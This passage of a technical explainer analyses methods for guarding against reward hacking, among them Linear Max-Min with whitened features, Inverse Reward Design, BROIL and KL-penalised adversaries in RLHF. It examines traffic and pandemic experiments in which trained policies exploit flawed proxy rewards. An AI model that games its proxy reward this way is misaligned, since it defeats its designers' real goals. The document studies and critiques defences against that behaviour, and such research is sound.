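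The blue tiles also stop being a problem, but only because nobody would put floor colour on the list. If someone did, the adversary would penalise blue tiles as heavily as it penalises closeness to people. The arithmetic still doesn't determine what matters, so the designer has to do that by choosing the features and their signs.

### Why the penalties stay smaller

The unstructured adversary responds to the full density ratio, while the linear adversary's choice depends on the trained policy only through the policy's average features. If the proxy is one of the features and we ignore the sign rule, the worst-case reward has the same formula as before, but with the density ratio replaced by its best linear prediction from the features. In the robot example, this reduces the χ² term from 15.7 to 2.6.

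Rare combinations of common features therefore do little to lower the worst-case reward. Suppose the operators drive fast near people once in a million trips and drive slowly on their other trips near people. The unstructured adversary gives this option a reward of about −865, while the linear adversary gives it −2.47, because the operators are still near people on a tenth of their trips, which limits the weight on clearance.

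This protection weakens as the designer adds features. Suppose the warehouse manager's objection leads the designer to add a third feature, "care", which is 0 when the robot drives fast near people and 1 otherwise. Three centred features can express every possible reward on four options, so the linear set without the sign rule now equals the unstructured set. Even with the sign rule, the worst reward for fast driving near people is again −8.02.

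This is partly an improvement, because the manager would agree that fast driving near people is the right thing to penalize. But the size of the penalty still depends on how rarely the operators did it, and would be about −865 if they did it once in a million trips. A penalty on a named feature can therefore be understandable but unreasonably large.

### How the program finds the weights

For a given policy, the program has to find the lowest return that any allowed set of weights can produce. Liu, Sun and Zheng attach a multiplier to each condition: λ₁ for the correlation, λ₂ for the mean and λ₃ for the variance. For fixed multipliers, the weights minimise

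$$\theta^\top v-\lambda_3\,\theta^\top Q\,\theta,\qquad \theta\ge 0$$

$$v=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi]-\lambda_1\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[P\phi]-\lambda_2\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\phi],\qquad Q=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\phi\phi^\top]$$

where *P* is the standardised proxy. This is a quadratic program, and it is an easy kind to solve when λ₃ is negative, because the expression then curves upwards. The matrix *Q* records how strongly the features vary together on the reference policy's data. It prevents a simple formula, since the best weight for one feature depends on the weights of the others.

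To get around this, Liu, Sun and Zheng whiten the features. They multiply the list of features by *Q*^(−1/2), the inverse of the matrix square root of *Q*, which produces new features that each have an average square of 1 on the reference data and don't vary together. The problem then splits into a separate one for each whitened feature. If *q*_*j* is the entry of *v* for whitened feature *j*, the program has to minimise *q*_*j*θ_*j* − λ₃θ_*j*², and the answer is

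$$\theta_j=\max\!\Big(0,\;\frac{q_j}{2\lambda_3}\Big)$$

(The main text of their paper and one part of its appendix have an extra minus sign here; later parts of the appendix give the correct form, used here.) Because λ₃ is negative, a feature gets weight only if *q*_*j* is negative. These are roughly the features on which the policy does worse than expected from its proxy reward.

The multipliers must make the weights meet the three conditions. In whitened features, the variance condition requires the squared weights to add up to one. The program finds the multipliers with a standard equation solver, starting with λ₁ and λ₂ at 0 and λ₃ at −1 and keeping λ₃ negative. For the robot, λ₁ is 1.72 and λ₃ is −0.74, while λ₂ drops out because the features are centred. The values of *q* are −0.62 and −1.34, so the whitened weights are 0.42 and 0.91. In the original features, the weights are 0.57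 and 2.97.

The agent trains for one round on the resulting reward, using an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The program then collects new behaviour from the updated policy and solves for the weights again. The adversary's reward is simple, but the policy is still a large neural network.

Whitening can change which rewards the sign rule allows. Liu, Sun and Zheng introduce the rule for the original features, but their solution applies it to the whitened ones, which are mixtures of the originals. Suppose two features on the same scale have a correlation of 0.8. Whitened weights of 1 and 0 satisfy the rule, but they correspond to weights of 1.49 and −0.75 on the original features, so the reward penalises a feature the designer said was good. If the correlation is −0.8 instead, a reward that values only one of the features has whitened weights of 0.89 and −0.45, so the rule excludes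 it even though the designer would have allowed it. The two versions of the rule agree in the robot example because its features are only weakly correlated.

The multipliers can also produce a reward outside the allowed set. Suppose the robot always drives fast on the clear route. A reward that penalises clearance would give this policy a lower return than one that favours it, but the sign rule forbids the penalty. The method then returns a compromise close to half the proxy, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 instead of 1. There λ₃ goes to 0, and the formula for the weights fails because it divides by λ₃. The compromise gives the policy a worst-case return of 0.54, while the only allowed candidate gives 0.61, so the error is at least on the cautious side. Liu, Sun and Zheng's proof that the unstructured solution is the true minimum requires the candidates to form a complete sphere, and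 the sign rule removes parts of it.

### Results in traffic and the pandemic

Liu, Sun and Zheng tested Linear Max-Min in two of their five environments, traffic (*r* = 0.3) and pandemic (*r* = 0.7). They compared it with unstructured Max-Min and with ORPO, the penalty method of Laidlaw and colleagues. The linear worst case in the next table uses only the proxy's three features in each environment. The reference policy's worst-case return is 0 by construction.

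| Method | Traffic, linear worst case | Traffic, true reward | Pandemic, linear worst case | Pandemic, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | −1,004 | 0 | −12.01 |
| ORPO | −0.69 | −666 | −2.41 | −12.84 |
| ORPO, longer ratio training | −0.44 | −799 | −1.36 | −11.06 |
| Max-Min | −0.06 | −750 | −1.11 | −11.01 |
| Linear Max-Min | 0.20 | −675 | 0.65 | −9.90 |

When the reward is restricted to weighted features, the worst-case returns are of a believable size. ORPO's traffic policy had an unstructured worst case of −19,600, but its linear worst case is −0.69. Linear Max-Min is the only method with positive linear worst-case returns, which would mean that its policies beat the reference policy under every reward in the linear set. It also earned more true reward than Max-Min in both environments. Its true reward came within 2% of ORPO's in traffic and was the highest of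 any method in the pandemic environment.

The pandemic figure of 0.65 is less trustworthy than the others. The squares of the reported weights usually sum to about one, as they should for whitened features, but the weights behind the 0.65 are 0.001, 0.23 and 0.02, whose squares sum to only 0.05. A reward that varies so little can't meet the correlation condition at 0.7, so either the solver failed or the paper contains a misprint.

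In another test, without an adversary, Liu, Sun and Zheng drew random weights between 0 and 1 for the features of the true reward, kept 1,000 sets of weights at each correlation level, and averaged each policy's return over them. Max-Min had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. Linear Max-Min did best at around 0.3 in traffic and from 0.7 to 0.9 in the pandemic, so its advantage was mostly near the correlation it had trained with. The reference policy did worst at every level. This seems a fairer test of ordinary mistakes in a proxy than the worst case, because most random weights correspond to a goal someone might have.

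Linear Max-Min gives up nearly all protection against the unstructured adversary. Its unstructured worst-case returns are −11,900 in traffic and −682,000 in the pandemic, compared with −268 and −63 for Max-Min. These figures depend on the same doubtful density ratios as the earlier ones, but the difference makes sense because, in training, the linear adversary does not penalize an agent for entering unusual states as long as its average features look good. Whether this matters depends on whether the feature list is complete.

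### When the list leaves something out

In both environments, the true reward includes a feature that is not in the proxy. The true traffic reward uses commute time instead of speed, and the true pandemic reward adds a political cost. The true reward was therefore outside the set that Linear Max-Min trained against, so the positive worst-case returns did not guarantee the good results on the true reward.

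Liu, Sun and Zheng also calculated the linear worst case using the true reward's features.

| Method | Traffic, proxy's features | Traffic, true reward's features | Pandemic, proxy's features | Pandemic, true reward's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | −0.69 | −0.83 | −2.41 | −2.65 |
| ORPO, longer ratio training | −0.44 | −0.45 | −1.36 | −1.36 |
| Max-Min | −0.06 | −0.06 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
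| Linear Max-Min | 0.20 | −0.12 | 0.65 | −0.17 |

Linear Max-Min loses its guarantee in both environments. In traffic it falls behind Max-Min, whose figure doesn't change. In the pandemic it still leads, but by less. Max-Min makes no assumption about features, so changing the feature list doesn't affect it.

In the pandemic environment, the true reward is the proxy plus the political term, so the difference between a policy's ordinary proxy and true returns is its political cost. Linear Max-Min has a proxy return of −5.93 and a true return of −9.90, so its political cost is 3.97. Max-Min and the reference policy have a political cost of zero to two decimal places. Linear Max-Min took politically costly measures because it trained with the shorter list of features, and nothing in its set of rewards penalized those measures. Its gains on the other features still gave it the best true return.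 ORPO finished below the reference policy only because of its political cost of 2.23.

Syed and Schapire include this kind of error in their guarantee. They define the representation error as the largest gap, in any state, between the true reward and the closest weighted sum of the features. An error of ε per step weakens their guarantee by at most 2ε per step on average. This bound is reassuring if the feature list is slightly wrong everywhere, but much less so if the list leaves out something that matters enormously in a few states, because the largest gap is then just as large.

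### Tasks without a usable list

Liu, Sun and Zheng left out the other three environments. In the glucose and chatbot environments, the proxy and the true reward each consist of a single feature. The adversary then has only one reward to choose, because after scaling to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the only reward with a positive weight is the feature itself. If that feature is the proxy, its correlation with the proxy is 1, so no candidate exists at any other *r*.

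The diabetes simulator offers more features because it reports many measures of the patient's health. Liu, Sun and Zheng say that choosing a sensible combination would take medical knowledge, and that an arbitrary choice could produce a proxy with little or no relation to the true reward. For chatbots, they note that some developers already build rewards from explicit rules, as linear models over interpretable features. A reward model's score doesn't come with a list of features, so someone would have to write one.

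The tomato environment was unsuitable for a different reason. Liu, Sun and Zheng found its reward hard to express as a clean set of features. "Standing at the sprinkler", which earns the proxy's bonus, could be defined as a feature, but a designer who thought to list it separately would probably have noticed that it was not part of the goal. In general, the approach works well when the designer is unsure about the weights of features already on the list, and much less well when the proxy is wrong in a way the designer hasn't thought of.

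### What the reference data must contain

The linear adversary requires every feature to vary on the reference policy's data, separately from the others, though the policy need not visit every state-action pair. If the operators were never near people, clearance would be constant, and the adversary could make its weight arbitrarily large without violating the conditions on the mean, variance and correlation. The matrix *Q* would also have no inverse, so whitening would fail. If the operators were near people on one trip in 10,000, the weight on clearance would be limited, but could still reach nearly 90.

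Liu, Sun and Zheng recommend a reference policy with varied behaviour, and report checking that *Q* was invertible and well behaved in their experiments. This check is hard to reconcile with the pandemic evaluation that includes political cost. The reference policy's political cost is 0 to two decimal places, so its data put almost no limit on the weight of that feature. The worst-case return of a policy with a political cost of 3.97 should then be extremely low or have no lower limit, so the reported −0.17 is probably much too favourable.

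The way the program estimates *Q* may explain this. It reweights samples from the current policy to approximate the reference policy, using another neural network to estimate the ratio of the two occupancies. The estimate can therefore miss whatever the current policy never does. The trained robot never drives slowly near people, so reweighting its trips would give an estimate that the operators are near people on about 1% of trips instead of 10%. The weight on clearance would then be about 8 instead of 3. The program could avoid this problem by averaging the features directly over the samples it already has from the reference policy.

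The adversary adds little training time when the list of features is short. Linear Max-Min took about as long to train as Max-Min. But the memory for *Q* grows with the square of the number of features, and the time to whiten them grows with the cube, so whitening 100 times as many features takes a million times as long.

A common shortcut for large matrices is to discard the directions in which the data hardly vary, but Liu, Sun and Zheng warn against it here. The reference data limit the weights least in those directions, so the adversary can make its most extreme choices there, and discarding them could badly distort the worst-case reward. But the estimate of *Q* is also least reliable in those directions, so a program that keeps them may find a worst case that consists mostly of sampling error.

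## What the adversary's weights do and do not tell a reader

Liu, Sun and Zheng argue that the weights from Linear Max-Min show which features a policy is most likely to exploit. Their traffic and pandemic experiments are a good test of this claim because researchers already know what is wrong with both proxies.

### The reported weights

Liu, Sun and Zheng calculated worst-case weights for four policies, three of which were trained without a feature list. The table uses the proxy's features. Headway is the distance to the car ahead. A higher value is better for every feature, so "acceleration" means gentle acceleration.

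| Policy | Traffic: velocity | Traffic: acceleration | Traffic: headway | Pandemic: infections | Pandemic: milder rules | Pandemic: smooth changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| ORPO, longer ratio training | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| Max-Min | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Linear Max-Min | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.001 | 0.23 | 0.02 |

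They conclude that headway is the traffic feature most exposed to reward hacking, because it has the highest weight for every policy except ORPO, where velocity's weight is slightly higher. Acceleration has low weights, so they suggest it is harder to exploit or already matches the reference policy's behaviour. In the pandemic environment, they call milder rules the most sensitive feature.

The traffic proxy's known flaw is that it rewards velocity, and the pandemic proxy leaves out political cost. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, report that a policy trained on the pandemic proxy keeps strict rules in place even when few people are infected.

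A correct diagnosis in traffic would therefore involve velocity. The sign rule prevents the adversary from penalising velocity, so the most it can do is give velocity less weight than the proxy does, and the clue might be a low weight rather than a high one. The proxy's weights are 1, 1 and 0.1, and Max-Min's worst-case reward nearly removes velocity, which would fit the known flaw. But this comparison only makes sense if both sets of weights are in the same units.

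In the pandemic environment, weights on the proxy's three features cannot show that a fourth is missing. Liu, Sun and Zheng also calculated weights for the features of the true reward, which include political cost. Political cost had a weight of 0.95 for ORPO and 0.97 for Linear Max-Min, the two policies that incurred political costs, and 0 for the other two. This is the best evidence for their claim, although it depends on someone having already listed political cost as a feature. In the traffic environment, the missing feature is commute time. It ranked first only for Linear Max-Min, with a weight of 0.91, and headway still ranked first for the other three policies.

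### Training points to a different culprit

Liu, Sun and Zheng also plotted the weights during Linear Max-Min's training. In traffic, acceleration had by far the largest weight, ranging from 0 to 2. Headway's weight never rose above about 0.05 and settled close to zero. They conclude that policies trained on the proxy tend to exploit aggressive acceleration, and that headway is less harmful or already well aligned with the reference policy.

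This is the opposite of the conclusion drawn from the final weights. Both accounts sound sensible, since a policy might well learn to accelerate hard or to follow other cars too closely. But it is easy to find an explanation for either set of weights, which is a reason to be careful with both accounts.

The worst-case reward depends on the policy, so weights from training need not match those for a finished policy. But this doesn't seem to explain the conflict. Linear Max-Min's final weights are 0.07 for acceleration and 0.76 for headway, yet the headway weight was close to zero for roughly the last 150 of its 250 training rounds. The policy probably changed little between the last round and the evaluation. The adversary could have switched abruptly between two nearly tied rewards, but it would have had to do so just as training ended.

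The pandemic results conflict too. Liu, Sun and Zheng conclude that the adversary consistently emphasised smooth changes, which had the steadiest weight during training, but that weight was 0.02 in the final evaluation. In describing the training, they also treat the milder-rules feature, which the plot labels "early-stage", as a measure of how the policy handles the early stages of infection. In this simulator, a stage is a level of lockdown rules, so anyone who misunderstood the label would draw the wrong lesson even from accurate weights.

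### Original and whitened features

A simpler explanation for the traffic conflict is that the two sets of weights are in different units. The program solves for weights on whitened features, which are rescaled mixtures of the originals. Partway through the derivation, Liu, Sun and Zheng drop the mark that distinguishes whitened features from the originals, so the same symbol could stand for either.

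The final weights probably apply to whitened features, in which case the squares of the weights in each set should add up to 1. Liu, Sun and Zheng report 16 sets, eight for the proxy's features and eight for the true reward's, and in 12 of them the sum of squares is between 0.92 and 1.02. Weights on the original features would give sums this close to 1 only if those features were already nearly white. The other four sums are 1.35, 1.28, 1.76 and 0.05, which neither interpretation explains.

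The training weights are harder to interpret. A whitened weight of 2 would violate the variance condition, so the plot may show weights on the original features or include rounds in which the solver failed. The code that Liu, Sun and Zheng released should show which explanation is right.

The conflict could come entirely from different units. Suppose the typical size is 20 for headway and 0.1 for acceleration, and the features don't vary together. Each whitened weight is then the original weight multiplied by the feature's typical size. Linear Max-Min's final weights of 0.76 for headway and 0.07 for acceleration would become 0.038 and 0.7 on the original features. Headway would look 11 times as important as acceleration in the whitened weights, and acceleration would look 18 times as important as headway in the original weights, although both sets describe the same reward. The typical sizes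 here are invented, but the converted weights fall within the ranges in the training plot.

If the features are correlated, even the feature names attached to the whitened weights are unreliable. To recover the original weights, a reader has to multiply the whitened ones by the whitening matrix, *Q*^(−1/2). In the earlier example of two features with a correlation of 0.8, this turned whitened weights of 1 and 0 into 1.49 and −0.75. Someone who saw only the 1 and the 0 would think the second feature didn't matter, when the reward penalises it.

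Features can be whitened in more than one way, and the choice affects the weights. Liu, Sun and Zheng mention the Cholesky decomposition, but their formula uses a matrix square root. With the usual Cholesky method, whitened weights of 1 and 0 in this example would mean that the reward depends only on the first feature. But a reward that depended only on the second feature would have whitened weights of 0.8 and 0.6, so a reader would rank the first feature higher even though the reward does not depend on it.

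### A large weight need not mean a weakness

Even in the original units, a weight measures how much the reward changes with a feature. Whether a policy is vulnerable also depends on how the policy changes that feature. In the delivery robot example, only one reward satisfied all the conditions, with weights of 0.57 for speed and 2.97 for clearance. The table uses that reward to compare the policy trained on speed with a careful policy that always drives fast on the clear route. Each change is relative to the human operators.

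| Feature | Weight | Change, trained policy | Effect on return | Change, careful policy | Effect on return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.57 | +0.49 | +0.28 | +0.54 | +0.31 |
| Clearance | 2.97 | −0.30 | −0.89 | +0.10 | +0.30 |
| Total | | | −0.61 | | +0.61 |

Clearance has the same large weight for both policies, but only the first policy loses reward because of it. The weights depend only on the operators' habits, the proxy and the assumed correlation, so they would be the same for any policy.

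Something similar may have happened in the pandemic experiment. If the program used three uncentred features and met its conditions exactly, at most two rewards would be possible, the same two for every policy. The weights for the first three pandemic policies are similar enough to be one reward plus estimation error. In that case, the high weight on milder rules comes from the reference data and the proxy, and it would appear even for a policy that handled the rules perfectly.

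The traffic weights differ more, and two rewards can't account for four different sets of weights. But the program estimates *Q* from each policy's own samples, so the sets may not be in the same whitened coordinates. Some of the differences between policies could come from the estimates of *Q*.

The worst-case returns are another reason to doubt that the largest weight marks a serious weakness. The worst-case reward for Max-Min's traffic policy puts a weight of 0.96 on headway, but the policy's return under that reward is only 0.06 standard deviations below the reference policy's. Linear Max-Min's traffic policy outperforms the reference policy even under its own worst-case reward, with a return 0.20 standard deviations higher.

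A weight of zero also needs careful interpretation. Liu, Sun and Zheng attribute the zero weights on political cost to the two policies having an expected political cost of exactly zero, which they say makes the correlation condition inactive for that feature. But the condition applies to the reference policy's data, so the trained policy's political cost shouldn't affect it. It does here because the program estimates the reference averages by reweighting the trained policy's samples. If political cost is zero in every sample, every term in the formula for its weight is also zero.

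Any other weight on political cost would give these policies the same return, so the zeros are not evidence of whether political cost matters. Neither policy exploits the missing feature, but a designer can learn that from the average political cost without solving for any weights.

### Unstable weights

The order of the weights can depend on the correlation level *r*, which the designer has to guess. For the delivery robot, raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.9 changes the weight on speed from 0.57 to 1.59 and the weight on clearance from 2.97 to 1.50. Speed now ranks first, although the robot, the operators and the proxy have not changed. Liu, Sun and Zheng report final weights at only one value of *r* in each environment.

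In the pandemic environment, all three weights fluctuated throughout the 260 rounds of training. Liu, Sun and Zheng attribute this to the adversary adapting as the policy changed, in an environment with complex dynamics. That is possible, because the worst reward in a max-min problem can reverse after a small change in the policy. But the program estimated the occupancies, *Q* and the feature averages from batches of only about 20 simulated epidemics of 192 steps each, so sampling error alone might produce large swings. If the plotted weights are whitened, changes in the coordinates from round to round could also move them.

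A researcher could easily separate these explanations by freezing the policy, collecting several new batches and solving for the weights each time. If the weights fluctuated as much as they did in training, the adversary's adaptation would not be the cause.

Features that vary together make the weights even less stable. Cars on an open road tend to drive faster and leave larger gaps, so velocity and headway probably rise together in the reference data. If they correlated at 0.99, a reward for velocity alone and a reward for headway alone would be almost indistinguishable on that data, and a small error in the estimates could move most of the weight from one to the other. A cautious reader would treat such features as a group. But a trained policy may raise velocity without raising headway, and then how the weight is divided between them has a large effect on the worst-case return.

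### Checking a diagnosis

The first step is to convert the weights back to the original features, in stated units. Multiplying each weight by the change in its feature then gives that feature's contribution to the worst-case return, as in the robot table. The contributions are better than the weights for comparing features, and for the traffic policies they would show whether headway lowered their worst-case return. A combination of features that amounts to shaping can also have large weights without affecting which policy is better, and using contributions avoids this problem.

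The next step is to repeat the calculation with different random seeds and different values of *r*. Liu, Sun and Zheng trained with five seeds and give a margin of error for every return but none for the weights, so a reader can't tell whether headway ranked first in all five runs or only on average.

A more demanding test is to change the proxy as the diagnosis suggests and train a new policy. If headway is the weak point in traffic, giving it more weight in the proxy should improve the true reward more than a comparable change to acceleration. Liu, Sun and Zheng suggest using the adversary's weights to revise a proxy, but they don't report trying it. The experiment would be fairly easy to run in their simulators, where the true reward is available to score the new policy.

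Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did something similar without an adversary. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, adds a learned correction to the designer's proxy reward. In each round, it trains a policy on the current reward, pairs runs of that policy with runs of the reference policy, and collects a preference between the runs in each pair. A neural network then learns a correction that fits these preferences.

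The answers alone don't determine the correction, because when the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, the program could either raise the reward of the better run or lower the reward of the worse one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add a penalty that favours lowering the worse one, since proxies often go wrong by rewarding bad behaviour too highly. They also penalise changes where the proxy already ranks a pair correctly. Without these penalties, training was less stable and the policies were worse.

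They tested the method on traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato tasks, using three random seeds and preferences simulated from the true reward. The repaired rewards produced policies that beat the reference policy on all four tasks. New policies trained on the repaired rewards with different seeds also did well, so the repair's success did not depend on one particular training run. Longer training gave equal or better results on the traffic and pandemic tasks, but eventually made the glucose policy worse.

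This correction could independently check what the adversary's weights suggest. If it mostly lowered the reward for following too closely, that would support the interpretation that headway is the problem. If it mostly lowered the reward for blocking the ramp, both interpretations of the weights would be wrong about the real problem.

### Asking people to use the weights

In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah propose four ways to measure how well people understand a linear reward:

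- People explain in their own words how the robot makes decisions, and how important each factor is.
- They pick the relevant features from a longer list and give them relative weights.
- They choose the best of several runs.
- They demonstrate the run that they think would earn the most reward.

Someone who has just seen the weights could do well on the first two by repeating them. The other two are more informative because people have to work out what the reward implies for behaviour. Sanneman and Shah warn that people may be unable to do this even if they understand every feature and weight. They expect a list of weights to work best in simple tasks and demonstrations of behaviour to work best in complex ones. Their paper proposes an experiment to test this but reports no results.

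Their score for demonstrations would need a small change for worst-case rewards. It divides the return of a person's run by the best run's return. If the best run earns 10 and the person's earns 8, the score is 0.8. Adding 10 to both returns raises it to 0.9, even though the person understands the reward no better. Liu, Sun and Zheng set the reference policy's return to zero, so the best run's return could be small, and ordinary mistakes would then look severe. Counting how often people choose the better of two runs avoids this problem.

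To test whether the traffic weights are informative, researchers could show them to one group of engineers, show a second group the same weights attached to the wrong features, and show a third only recordings of the policy. Each group would then predict which of two new runs the adversary's reward scores higher. The second group matters because people can explain almost any set of weights, as the two accounts of the traffic experiment show. If the first group did no better than the third, the weights would have added nothing to what engineers can learn from the recordings.

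*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) reports a user study of a related kind of explanation. A robot named the features it was uncertain about, and people then guided its arm to demonstrate the task. The robot recovered the intended reward better from these demonstrations than from those of people who had no guidance or who saw a run of its behaviour. But this result also depended on the robot learning under the assumption that people had attended to the features it named. The researchers could justify this assumption only when the robot had directed people's attention to those features. When they gave the other conditions the correct weighting too, the gap narrowed substantially.

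The study also found a drawback to naming features, which was that people's demonstrations varied more on the features the robot had not named. This suggests that people paid less attention to those features. Similarly, a traffic engineer who read that headway was the weak point might look less carefully at velocity.

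## Limiting the adversary by evidence, by regret and by questions to people

A list of features restricts the form of the reward, which helps only if the designer knows which features to include. Other restrictions work for rewards of any form. A designer can limit the adversary to rewards consistent with evidence about the true reward, judge a policy by how much better another policy could have done, or ask people about the rewards that would cause the most trouble.

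### Treating the proxy as evidence

People write a proxy with particular situations in mind and usually check that it works there. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the proxy as an observation about the true reward, made in those situations. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training maps contain only dirt, grass and targets. The robot later encounters lava, which her proxy doesn't penalise. If it took the proxy literally, it would drive straight through the lava.

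A reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour on Alice's training maps, so her proxy is no evidence about lava. It is good evidence about grass, though, because a robot that ignored grass would have behaved differently in training.

To make this precise, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment. For rewards with feature weights *w*, the probability of each possible true reward given the proxy *w̃* is then

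$$P(w\mid\tilde w)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp(\beta\,w^\top\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

Here φ̃ is the average feature totals that a robot produces in training when it follows the proxy, *P*(*w*) is the prior probability of the reward, and β measures how good the designer is at writing proxies. *Z*(*w*) adds up the numerator over every proxy the designer could have written. Without *Z*(*w*), a reward that gave high scores to all behaviour would look likely for that reason alone. Computing *Z* exactly would require solving a planning problem for each possible proxy, so the researchers approximate it. One approximation uses a sample of proxies. The other infers a reward as if the robot had watched about β demonstrations with feature totals φ̃.

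The training maps contain no lava, so its weight has no effect on the fraction. If the prior treats the weights as independent, seeing the proxy does not change the robot's belief about lava.

The robot then draws a set of rewards from this posterior distribution and looks for the path with the best worst case across them. Suppose the lava weights in the sample range from −1 to 1 and each extra step reduces the reward by 0.1. Crossing one square of lava could reduce the reward by 1, while a detour of four extra steps reduces it by 0.4, so the robot takes the detour. With a correlation set, the reward for lava could fall without limit if the reference policy never met lava. Here the prior stops it at −1, which is a plausible worst case if the prior is plausible.

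The researchers tested this on maps with 5% lava and counted the runs in which the robot touched it. In one version, two sensors agreed about every kind of terrain in training, but on lava one sensor indicated a target and the other indicated grass. A literal robot could head for the lava, while the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors agreed on. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 numbers for each square. It still mostly avoided lava when Alice fitted her proxy directly to those numbers. All the methods did worse when she fitted it to the output of a terrain classifier, which sometimes mistook lava for a target.

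This kind of caution also keeps the robot away from good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, which the robot would avoid for the same reason it avoids lava.

Mistaken evidence can be more dangerous. Suppose the program wrongly assumes that Alice's training maps contained lava. Her proxy would then appear to have sent the robot through lava with her approval, so the program would infer that lava is harmless. The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. If the robot described terrain only by its red, green and blue colour values, perhaps no weighted sum of them would express what Alice wants. Finally, the model assumes that designers make independent errors, which is doubtful if a designer always overlooks the same kind of problem.

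### Why a cautious planner needs a baseline

Like other max-min methods, planning for the worst case over a posterior depends on where each reward's zero is set. In the table, a robot must choose between two actions, and the posterior contains two candidate rewards.

| Action | First candidate | Second candidate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| A, measured from B | 8 | −1 | −1 |
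| B, measured from B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the original numbers, A has the better worst case, but B does if someone redefines the features so that B's are all zero. A cautious robot then picks B unless A scores higher under every candidate reward. A feature's zero point is usually arbitrary, so the robot's choice would be arbitrary too.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measure each reward relative to a baseline, and they tried three. Giving the starting state a reward of zero makes the robot tend to stay put when unsure. Giving the average features from training a reward of zero makes it fall back on familiar behaviour. The third baseline compares each path with all the other paths available under the same reward. The training average worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. The correlation set already has such a baseline, since every candidate reward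 gives the reference policy a return of zero.

They also found that the robot avoided lava more reliably when it took the worst sampled reward separately at each step. A small sample may not contain a single reward that penalises every unfamiliar kind of terrain, but it probably contains at least one reward that penalises each kind. Taking the worst reward at each step gives the adversary a separate choice every time, as in a rectangular set. The penalties along a path can then come from several incompatible rewards, so the combined reward may be very unlikely under the posterior.

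### Averaging over the worst part of the posterior

The worst of 2,000 sampled rewards is usually more extreme than the worst of 20, so a planner that looks only at the minimum becomes more cautious as its sample grows. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, avoid this with a method called BROIL, which maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[J(\pi,R)]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[J(\pi,R)]$$

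The conditional value at risk, CVaR, is the policy's average return over the worst 1 − α of the posterior. With 2,000 equally likely samples and α at 0.95, it is the average of the 100 lowest returns. The designer sets λ between 0, where only this tail matters, and 1, where risk has no effect. A self-driving car that sees an unknown object on the road should probably have a lower λ than a vacuum cleaner that sees an unknown pattern on the floor.

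Because returns are linear in the reward, the average of those 100 returns is the return under the average of the 100 rewards. This average reward serves as the worst-case reward. Its values stay within the range of the samples, so it excludes the enormous penalties of the correlation set unless the posterior contains them too. But averaging can hide disagreement. If half the reward functions in the tail reward a behaviour and the other half penalise it equally, their average neither rewards nor penalises it.

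Brown and colleagues tried the method on a factory machine that ages through four states. At each step the factory can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing is usually cheap, but it carries a small chance of a very high cost, which grows as the machine ages. At λ = 1 the factory never replaced parts. At λ = 0, with α at 0.99, it always replaced them in the oldest state and sometimes in the two states before it. Values of λ in between slightly reduced the average return and removed much of the risk.

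In another test, a demonstrator crossed part of a grid on white squares and avoided red ones, without revealing how bad red was. The researchers compared BROIL with a method that assumes a fully adversarial reward, the linear-programming successor to Syed and Schapire's game. That method avoided red squares, but it also tried to match the demonstrator's feature totals, so it moved partly at random and didn't always reach the exit quickly. When BROIL measured returns relative to the demonstrator's and gave most weight to the worst outcomes, it avoided red and headed for the exit. When it used plain returns, it cut through one red square, because white squares might also carry a penalty and a long walk over them could be worse. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends BROIL to larger problems, using a posterior learned from preferences between demonstrations.

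Brown and colleagues say that BROIL doesn't guarantee safety. It protects only against rewards to which the posterior assigns some probability, and it gives unlikely ones little weight. A reward with a probability of 0.1% makes up at most 2% of the worst 5%. This is a good way to treat an absurd reward, but the true reward also gets little weight if the posterior wrongly assigns it a low probability.

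### Charging the adversary for unlikely rewards

An adversary can also be free to move away from the posterior as long as it pays for doing so. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, work this out for language models trained on human feedback. For each answer, they replace the reward model's single score with a distribution *p* of possible scores. The adversary can switch to any other distribution *Q*, at a price of β times the KL divergence of *Q* from *p*. Its best choice multiplies the probability of each score *r* by e^(−*r*/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. Including the price, the answer is then worth

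$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

Suppose a developer has ten reward models. Eight of them give an answer a score of 1 and two give it −1, so the mean is 0.6.

| β | Probability of −1 after tilting | Effective reward | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | −0.84 | −2.60 |

A large β penalizes changes so heavily that the adversary makes almost none, and the effective reward stays close to the mean. With a small β, the adversary moves nearly all the probability to the lowest score. At β = 0.1, the result is −0.84 instead of −1 because it includes a penalty of 0.1 × log(1/0.2), or about 0.16.

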